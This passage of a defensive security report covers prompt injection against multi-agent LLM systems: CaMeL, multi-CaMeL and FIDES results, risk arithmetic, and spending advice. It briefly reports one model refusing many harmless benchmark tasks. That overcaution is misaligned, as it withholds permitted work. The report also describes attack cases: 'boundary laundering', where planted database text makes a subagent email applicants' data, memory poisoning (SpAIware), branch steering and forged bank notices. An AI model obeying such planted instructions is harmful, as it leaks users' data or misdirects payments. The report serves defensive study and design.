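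Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks. After they excluded misjudged cases, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against any agent whose tool calls had to pass the policies. Without the policies, FIDES let 21 injections through, because the planning model could still reveal hidden text to itself.

Hiding untrusted text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under the policies. In the banking tasks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without policies and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. FIDES outperformed the ordinary agent under the same policies in three of the four groups of tasks, and its average lead doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points when Costa and colleagues switched to OpenAI's stronger o1 model. Many of the remaining banking failures were intentional, because those tasks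 told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version for developers. Its default is risky because it treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the tool that opens invoices would lose the protection where it matters most. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make the default stricter, and Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access suggests that it should.

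A system can also lose track of which text is untrusted when it stores that text. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub added to GitHub's tools mark files in private repositories as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into one of them. Dongol modelled SpAIware, a real attack of this type in which a web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction and leaked the user's messages. In Dongol's model, the defence worked only when it treated the memory as untrusted.

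A cheap model seems a natural choice for the quarantined role. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a smaller model because extracting data is probably easier than writing a plan. It could run on the user's computer, so the planning model's provider would never receive the documents. Microsoft's sample programs for FIDES use the small GPT-4o mini in this role, but they don't measure how many more mistakes it makes. Costa and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading in each of their tests.

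### Protected agents that fail together

CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested several CaMeL agents working together and found that an attacker could hijack the system even though each agent was protected.

Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send Slack messages and emails. Each is a complete CaMeL agent running on GPT-5.2, with its own privileged and quarantined models. The user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

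1. The database agent fetches the records and returns them. Its privileged model never sees them.
2. The orchestrator's program has the quarantined model summarise the records. The summary still contains the instruction, but the orchestrator's privileged model doesn't see it either.
3. The program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treats this whole sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction as part of the request and writes a program that sends the Slack message and the email.

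No agent broke CaMeL's rules. The failure occurred because untrusted text became a trusted instruction when one agent passed it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It could happen in the office if the orchestrator asked an email subagent to "send the bookkeeper this summary" and the summary contained the hidden line from attack A.

The agents in this test had no security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues wanted to know whether untrusted text could change the plan. A policy that allowed emails only to listed addresses would have prevented the leak. A policy based on provenance tags might not have, because the attacker's address reached the notification agent inside a request that the agent trusted.

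Protecting each agent separately is still worthwhile. The *OMNI-LEAK* attack works only if a database agent adds a query for private data, and it failed in all five trials when every agent used CaMeL.

### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Their proof covers trees of agents, in which each subagent has one parent, treats that parent as its user and returns its results as a tool would.

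Such a system has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone determines its plan of tool calls. According to the theorem, a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data can't have this property, even if every agent has it individually.

The theorem depends on what Peters-Gill and colleagues call an expressivity assumption. For any tool an agent has, including a subagent, some request must make the agent use the tool and return the result. For any two of its tools, some request must also make the agent use one and then write the input for the other from the result. The two may be the same tool used twice.

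If an agent that reads untrusted data has a subagent, some request will make the agent use that data to write the subagent's instruction. If it has no subagent, it must have a parent, and some request will make the parent get the data from the agent and use it to write the agent's next instruction. In both cases, untrusted data ends up in an instruction that an agent trusts.

Even the original office assistant, with one orchestrator and one reader, fits this description. The bookkeeper only has to say, "Find out which documents this invoice refers to, then have the reader check them." People often make such requests, so the assumption is reasonable for a general assistant. But the theorem proves only that some request exposes the system, not how many do. A company could avoid the problem by having its reader accept a file name and a choice of field instead of free text, so the attacker's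 sentence could never become the reader's instruction.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to a subagent into an instruction and a set of data. In the office, the orchestrator's program would ask for an email like this:

```python
email_agent(
    message="Email the summary to the bookkeeper.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The subagent's privileged model reads the message and writes a program. The program fetches the summary only when it runs, so an instruction hidden in the summary never reaches the model.

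The interpreter enforces the separation, rather than relying on the orchestrator to apply it, by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output. Each subagent's plan then depends only on trusted instructions. Replacing each request to a subagent with the plan the subagent makes for it gives a single plan for the whole system, determined by the user's request, which restores control-flow integrity.

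Multi-CaMeL also keeps the provenance tags on data that moves between agents. Policies require this, though control-flow integrity doesn't. Without the tags, a payment subagent couldn't detect that an account number had come from a forged notice two agents earlier.

### Attack success and lost work

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents and adds an orchestrator. In the banking tasks, for example, one subagent reads files, another makes payments and a third manages the user's account. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, and they tested each model on 949 task-attack pairs under each design. The task completion figures in the table come from runs without an attack.

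| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: separate CaMeL agents | Attack success: multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: separate CaMeL agents | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
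| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% comes from about nine attacks, all of which involved boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send Dora feedback on her website. The orchestrator's program copied the site's text into its request to the Slack subagent, which followed an instruction in the text and sent a malicious link to someone else.

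These attacks were not written to exploit the boundary between agents, so an attacker who knew the design could probably succeed much more than 0.2% of the time. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are stronger evidence because there is a reason to expect them from its design.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general robustness. The attacks may have been too weak, and attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition beat every frontier model they faced.

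The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also misleading. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against it and 24.6% against the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.3% for Pro, so it probably failed to complete many of the attacks it attempted. This may not explain the whole gap, since reducing Pro's attack success rate in the same proportion would still give about 9%.

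Agents complete far fewer tasks with this protection. GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of tasks without CaMeL and 24.7% with multi-CaMeL. Most of that drop came from CaMeL itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL as generally modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models lost more than a third of the tasks they could still complete as separate CaMeL agents.

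Stronger models' completion rates usually fell less. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. But a strong model doesn't guarantee a small loss. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by 20.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 8.0.

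Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If an invoice mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can decide to open the credit note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that.

Some failures resembled attack B but involved no attacker. A subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar, and the parent's program continued as normal. In the same way, an office program could pay February's invoice again in March if the reader returned it in place of March's. The program should therefore have the reader also return the invoice's date and number, and check both before paying.

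These results don't show whether a cheap quarantined model would work, because each test used the same model in every role. Flash Lite completed only 7.2% of tasks under multi-CaMeL, possibly because it wrote poor plans, read badly, or both. Pairing GPT-5.5 as the privileged model with Flash Lite as the quarantined one would better test whether a cheap model can handle the reading.

### What an attacker can still do within the plan

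Control-flow integrity still permits branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing steps run. Suppose the office's program pays overdue invoices immediately and holds the rest for the bookkeeper's approval. A fraudster can avoid the approval by writing "overdue" on an invoice. The office should apply the same checks to every branch that ends in a payment.

A stricter property would require that changes to untrusted data have no effect on the agent's actions, which would rule out branch steering. But an assistant that pays the amount printed on an invoice could never satisfy it, so the office has to accept some influence from untrusted data and limit the effects.

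Provenance tags can miss leaks that occur through a plan's choice of branch. Dongol returns to the plan that sends an attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, this time with tags. The tags mark both numbers as public, so the policy allows either message, even when an injection has made the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to stop this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol's proofs cover only the normal mode.

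Garby and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false, then changes it to true if an invoice contains a request for immediate payment. If the invoice contains no such request, `urgent` stays false and keeps its trusted tag, even though its value now reveals something about the invoice. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so its ban on untrusted data in messages may miss such cases. The proof that Multi-CaMeL preserves control-flow integrity assumes that the software enforces the ban perfectly.

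Dongol's own guarantee covers leaks of the user's private data. It compares an agent with a reference version that has the same plan and policies but whose quarantined model always answers honestly. The agent is secure if an injection lets an attacker distinguish only between possible values of the private data that the attacker could also distinguish by sending something to the reference version. An assistant that is supposed to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore still count as secure when it does so.

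CaMeL-style tags secure Dongol's earlier example, in which the quarantined model could leak the user's private notes in a reply. But the policy refuses every reply, including legitimate ones, because all of them depend on the notes. An agent that did nothing would also be secure in this sense, so developers have to measure separately how much work an agent completes. The guarantee fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for example in an error message. Showing only which tool the software refused to call is harmless in this example.

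Attack B is outside Dongol's guarantee because paying the wrong account needn't reveal any private data. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent it either, since the payment was always part of the plan. Only the rule about where account numbers come from protects the office from this attack.

Dongol's proofs don't cover systems of several agents, and multi-CaMeL's proof covers only trees of agents. Untrusted text can reach a privileged model by other routes if agents message each other directly, share a memory or remember earlier requests from different parents. The members of the coding team in *Mind Viruses* could all write to one another, so the team would need a rule for each of those messages.

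## Where money spent on robustness buys the most security

The office can spend its security budget on a better reader, tighter permissions, narrower return values or checks against its own records. A simple probability model shows how much each could achieve against attack A. The ranking changes for attack B, so forged evidence needs a separate calculation.

### A risk model for injected instructions

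An injected instruction has to get through three stages to do harm, so the risk from one attack is

risk = q × r × a

Here q is the chance that the reader obeys the instruction, and r is the chance that the instruction then reaches an agent that can act on it and does so. The last factor, a, is the chance that the system allows the act. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column gives the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts.

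| Change | q | r | a | Risk per attack | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Over 99.9% |
| Reader twice as robust | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Tighter permissions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 64% |
| Fixed-field return values | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.008 | 33% |
| Fixed fields and tighter permissions | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 4% |

Halving any factor halves the risk, so the ranking depends only on how far each factor can fall. A reader would have to become twenty-five times as robust (q = 0.016) to cut the risk as much as the fixed fields do. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, a large one for a single generation, cut the success rate of persistent attackers by about two thirds. Such gains are still worth taking when a new model brings them at a similar price, but a reader that is only twice as robust makes almost no difference against someone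 who sends fifty invoices.

The fifty-attempt column treats attempts as independent, which is a poor description of permissions. A value of a = 0.1 could mean that the software blocks nine out of ten kinds of harmful act and always allows the tenth, in which case a is 1 for an attacker who discovers the tenth. The office therefore learns more from a list of the harmful acts that remain possible than from the share it has blocked.

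### When the three factors are not independent

The office could test its reader and orchestrator separately and multiply their average failure rates, but the result is correct only if text that fools the reader is no more likely than other text to fool the orchestrator. A well-written attack probably fools both, so the result would be too low.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds wording that fools a strong orchestrator can therefore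 expect it to work on many cheap readers too, although in a pipeline the wording also has to remain in the reader's summary to reach the orchestrator.

The effect on the risk can be large. Suppose half of all attacks are clumsy, with q and r both at 0.1, and half are skilful, with q at 0.7 and r at 0.9. The clumsy attacks succeed with probability 0.01 and the skilful ones with probability 0.63, so the average is 0.32. Multiplying the average q and r, which are still 0.4 and 0.5, still gives 0.20.

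The factor a can also depend on the models. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, points out that an injection can override a limit that exists only in a prompt, because the prompt doesn't block any command. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead keeps each session's permissions in software outside the models. Under its rules, the damage an agent could do never grows when it delegates work to another agent. This held in tests on 99 delegation chains, two to eight levels deep.

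### The same calculation for forged evidence

For attack B, let b be the chance that the reader believes the forgery, r the chance that another agent then acts on the false claim, and a the chance that the system allows the payment. The forger's skill matters a lot, so the table separates a careless forgery, with a wrong date or a missing reference number, from a careful one. The values are again invented, but they roughly follow the pattern in some of Wang and Mannby's tests.

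| Change | Careless forgery: b × r × a | Risk | Careful forgery: b × r × a | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Fixed fields, including the account number | 0.4 × 1 × 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 × 1 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Orchestrator compares the notice with the old record | 0.4 × 0.05 × 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Stronger reader | 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 | 0.90 |
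| Software pays only accounts already on file | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 | 0.009 |

Fixed fields were the best single use of money against attack A, but they make things worse here. An account number fits into its field, and the reader no longer has anywhere to mention that the notice lacks a reference number. Ordinary permissions don't help either, because paying suppliers is the assistant's job.

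A stronger reader and a check against the old record both work well against careless forgeries but do little against careful ones, since a genuine notice of new bank details also contradicts the old record. Only the rule about where account numbers come from works against both. A small risk remains because someone might corrupt the supplier records, for instance by persuading an employee to enter the new number without calling the supplier.

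A second cheap reader might seem a bargain. If each reader accepts 40% of careless forgeries and the two err independently, both will accept the same forgery only 16% of the time.

But models tend to share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, which is another reason to buy the second reader from a different company. But more accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so shared mistakes may not become less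 common as models improve. A forger could also try to make an invoice that fools several models at once, which these exam questions were not written to do.

### When the weakest link decides everything

A system is only as safe as its weakest agent if the attacker can choose which agent to attack. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied shared goods such as flood protection. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets, while under the best-shot rule the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies both rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. A city with one wall of uneven height is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, while the safety of a city with several walls depends on the highest one.

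Suppose the office adds two more readers, one for email and one for suppliers' websites. Injected instructions fool the invoice and email readers 5% of the time and the website reader 40% of the time, and all three report to the same orchestrator. An attacker who can use any of these routes will put the instruction on a website, so improving the invoice reader from 5% to 1% doesn't reduce the risk. Improving the website reader to 5% cuts it to an eighth. To reduce the risk further, the office has to improve all three readers, so each further gain costs about three times as much.

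Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, prove that a version of this strategy is optimal. When an attacker can defeat the system by breaking any one component, the defender should spend on the component that most attracts the attacker until it is no more attractive than the next, and then protect both evenly. Their proof assumes that each dollar spent raises the attacker's costs by the same amount on every component. If the website reader were very expensive to improve, the office might do better to stop reading websites.

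The rule doesn't apply if the attacker can't choose which subagent to attack. A fraudster who can only send invoices can't exploit a weakness in the subagent that reads websites.

Varian also shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people contribute to it, because a larger group is likely to include someone less careful. This could matter for large teams of agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand. If they all run on one model, they are all about equally easy to fool, and the attacker mainly gains more attempts. A few subagents on a much cheaper model would be a bigger risk, especially if nobody remembered they were there.

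### When every layer has to fail

The reader, the orchestrator and the permissions work more like Varian's several walls, because an attack has to get past all of them. If the software never allowed the harmful act, the reader's weakness wouldn't matter. In practice, every layer lets some attacks through, so each still affects the product q × r × a.

So the office shouldn't automatically repair its weakest layer. If q is 0.4 and a is 0.1, halving q halves the risk, while reducing a to 0.01 cuts it to a tenth. If both improvements cost the same, the office should reduce a, even though the reader is the weaker layer.

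Azaiez and Bier reach a similar-sounding conclusion for a different reason. In their model, if every layer must fail and all cost the same to attack, the defender should strengthen the most robust layer first. A rational attacker tests that layer early, to avoid wasting effort on the others if the attack is hopeless. But an attacker who injects an instruction can't choose the order, because the instruction always reaches the reader first. Their model also assumes that the defender raises the cost of an attack without making it less likely to succeed. They acknowledge that this fits poorly where attacks cost almost nothing, as many computer attacks do. Sending another invoice costs an attacker almost nothing.

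Attackers also switch to other methods when a defence works. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that after British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. Similarly, a fraudster who can no longer change a supplier's account number might send convincing invoices in the name of a new supplier.

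Böhme and Moore therefore argue that it can be rational to leave some gaps and close them once attackers reveal which ones matter. In one version of their model, a moderately uncertain defender who must buy all defences in advance installs 12 and earns a 31% return. A defender who can add more later starts with 9 and earns 53%, but suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. Each attack in the model costs $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from a few. The office could take this approach with small billing errors, but not with its client list, which it can't get back.

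### Diminishing returns

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the loss if it does. Suppose the office has a 50% chance of facing one serious attack each year, which would cost $20,000 if it succeeded. If the attack's chance of success is the original 0.20, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and a reader twice as robust saves $1,000 of that. If tighter permissions have already reduced that chance to 0.02, the expected loss is only $200, and the same reader saves $100.

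These are diminishing returns, which Gordon and Loeb assume for security spending in general. A company should keep spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of formulas relating spending to safety, they prove that a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the investment, which is $740 a year for this office.

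That percentage is not a safe basis for a budget. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs cases within the same framework where the best level of spending approaches 50%, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat constant, whereas real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a strategic attacker and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more.

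The office's most vulnerable asset may not be the best one to protect, because it may be too expensive to make safe. This may be true of an assistant that has to "deal with whatever is in my inbox". Taking away its payment tool would cost less than trying to make it resist every possible email.

### Rereading one document in twenty

Wang and Mannby note that delegating to a cheaper model often reduces the price per token tenfold. If reading every document with the cheap model costs 1, reading them all with the strong model costs 10. Keeping the cheap reader and having the orchestrator reread 5% of the documents costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5.

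The price gap between current models is wider. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic prices at $8 per million input tokens, costs 80 times as much. If Haiku reads everything and a stronger model rereads 5% of it, the total is 3 times the cost of Haiku alone with Opus or 5 times with Fable, compared with 40 or 80 times for replacing Haiku entirely.

For a small office, however, the sums involved are small. Fifty invoices of 2,500 tokens each cost about one cent to read with Haiku 5.5 and 50 cents with Opus 5.5. The real bill would be somewhat higher, because the model also writes answers and may process the same text more than once. Wang and Mannby advise engineers not to put a cheaper reader between a system and evidence that has to be right. Following that advice here costs perhaps a dollar a week, so the office should use the strong reader. A company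 whose agents read 10,000 web pages a day would pay about $2.50 with Haiku and $100 with Opus, so using Haiku for every page and rereading 5% of them with Opus, for a total of $7.50, is much more attractive.

The security gained from rereading depends on which documents the company picks. A random 5% includes only one forged document in twenty, so even perfect rereading would reduce a risk of 0.20 to 0.19. Random checks are better at exposing a campaign. If an attacker sends fifty forged invoices, the orchestrator has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of rereading at least one, though some of the payments may have gone out by then.

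If the orchestrator rereads only the documents that look suspicious, it may miss forgeries, because attackers try to make them look ordinary. The cheap subagent shouldn't choose which documents get reread either, because it is unlikely to flag a forged notice it has accepted as genuine. Attackers can also evade a fixed threshold. If the orchestrator rereads every invoice above $5,000, a fraudster who learns of the rule will submit one for $4,900.

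A better rule selects documents by a feature the attack needs. The fraudster in attack B needs the money to go to a new account, so if software selects every document that would lead to a payment to an account not on file, the forgery can't both avoid selection and succeed. The rest of the 5% can go to random checks, which may catch frauds that nobody thought of when writing the rule.

An attacker could also send hundreds of false notices of new bank details to use up the rereading budget. If the budget runs out, the software should hold the remaining payments instead of releasing them unread.

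A fresh copy of the orchestrator's model, without tools, is better suited to the rereading than the orchestrator itself, because the original text might contain an injected instruction as well as a forgery. The copy costs the same and can return its verdict in fixed fields.

### Four defences measured on one system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences, separately and together, on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They used 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column is the average of the other columns, weighted by the number of kinds of attack in each group.

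| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Control of the orchestrator | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters on messages entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Separate tool permissions for each agent | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
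| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The weighted average matches the 31.2% figure but gives 3.2% for the combination, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, the combination did much better than any single defence.

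Tool permissions come last in this ranking but did very well in the risk model when tightened, because the ranking and the model measure different things. Paul and Nandy count an attack as successful if it makes an agent act outside its intended role, which includes corrupting an answer as well as stealing data. Permissions don't stop an attack from misleading the agent, but in these tests they stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. A buyer who cares about losses should give them more weight than their rank in the table suggests.

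The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so an outsider can't forge a message from an agent. But in attack A the office's own reader writes the harmful report, and would sign it like any other. The record of each message's origin might help if the orchestrator treated everything derived from an invoice as untrusted, but Paul and Nandy say only that agents quarantine unsigned messages. The office shouldn't expect signatures alone to reduce this kind of attack by 91%, as they did in the test.

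The defences add little delay, about 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task with 15 messages. False alarms may be more of a nuisance, since the filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 30% of 15-message tasks would set off at least one false alarm.

The test provides limited evidence about current systems. Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all now old. For each kind of attack, they report the highest success rate among the three models, so the figures describe a worst case rather than any one model. They refined the attacks to get past the instructions in the prompts, but didn't adapt them to the four defences. An attacker who did so would probably succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

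### What a research assistant should buy first

An assistant that searches the open web and writes reports for a person should have no access to private data and no tools beyond searching and reading. This restriction costs almost nothing. With it in place, an injected instruction can do little harm beyond making the report misleading, so the main risk becomes forged evidence.

The next money should go toward having each cheap subagent that reads web pages quote the sentences that support its claims, along with the page's URL and date. Ordinary software can then check that those sentences appear on the page. This catches invented quotations and gives the orchestrator some of the original evidence, though it can't show that what the page says is true.

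The next priority is selective rereading. Once the assistant has a draft, a strong model should reread the pages behind its main conclusions and check whether those pages rely on the same original source. An attacker can't easily avoid this check, because a planted claim has to influence a conclusion to be worth planting. Using a strong reader for every page should come last, except on subjects such as medicine, where one false claim could do serious harm. Fixed fields are a poor use of money here because the assistant can't list the possible findings in advance.

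### What an email and payments assistant should buy first

The office assistant should start with rules enforced in software. Account numbers come from the office's own records, new ones must be confirmed by phone, and email goes only to approved addresses. These rules protect against the largest losses even if every model fails.

Fixed fields for invoices come next, with a separate reader for each document. They should limit this assistant's useful work much less than a design like CaMeL limits a general assistant's. At fifty invoices a week, the strong reader costs so little that it can be added at the same time. At a much larger volume, the assistant should keep the cheap reader and reread the documents that contain a request to change the supplier records.

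Filters and detection of unusual messages can wait. They would catch some crude attacks, but they would also create false alarms for the bookkeeper to deal with, and the software rules already block the most expensive outcomes.

### What a coding agent should buy first

A coding agent usually needs a shell, so its owner should pay first for the sandbox, network limits and protected credentials that Rehberger recommends. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded less often on coding agents (2.51%) than on agents using other tools (4.82%). The researchers suggest that coding agents may have done better because the coding scenarios resembled the models' safety training. Their advantage is small compared with the harm a shell can do.

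The owner should next spend money on the reader, because bug reports don't fit well into fixed fields, as Jacob and colleagues' results showed. A strong model should read anything from outside the company that will influence the code, but a cheap one can search files that only trusted colleagues can change.

In a repository, it costs little to check a subagent's report against the source by running a search or a test. The owner should require such a check before the agent acts on the report, and have a person review changes before they reach users. A test won't reveal every backdoor, so the reviewer should focus on changes that affect passwords, network access or the installation of outside software.
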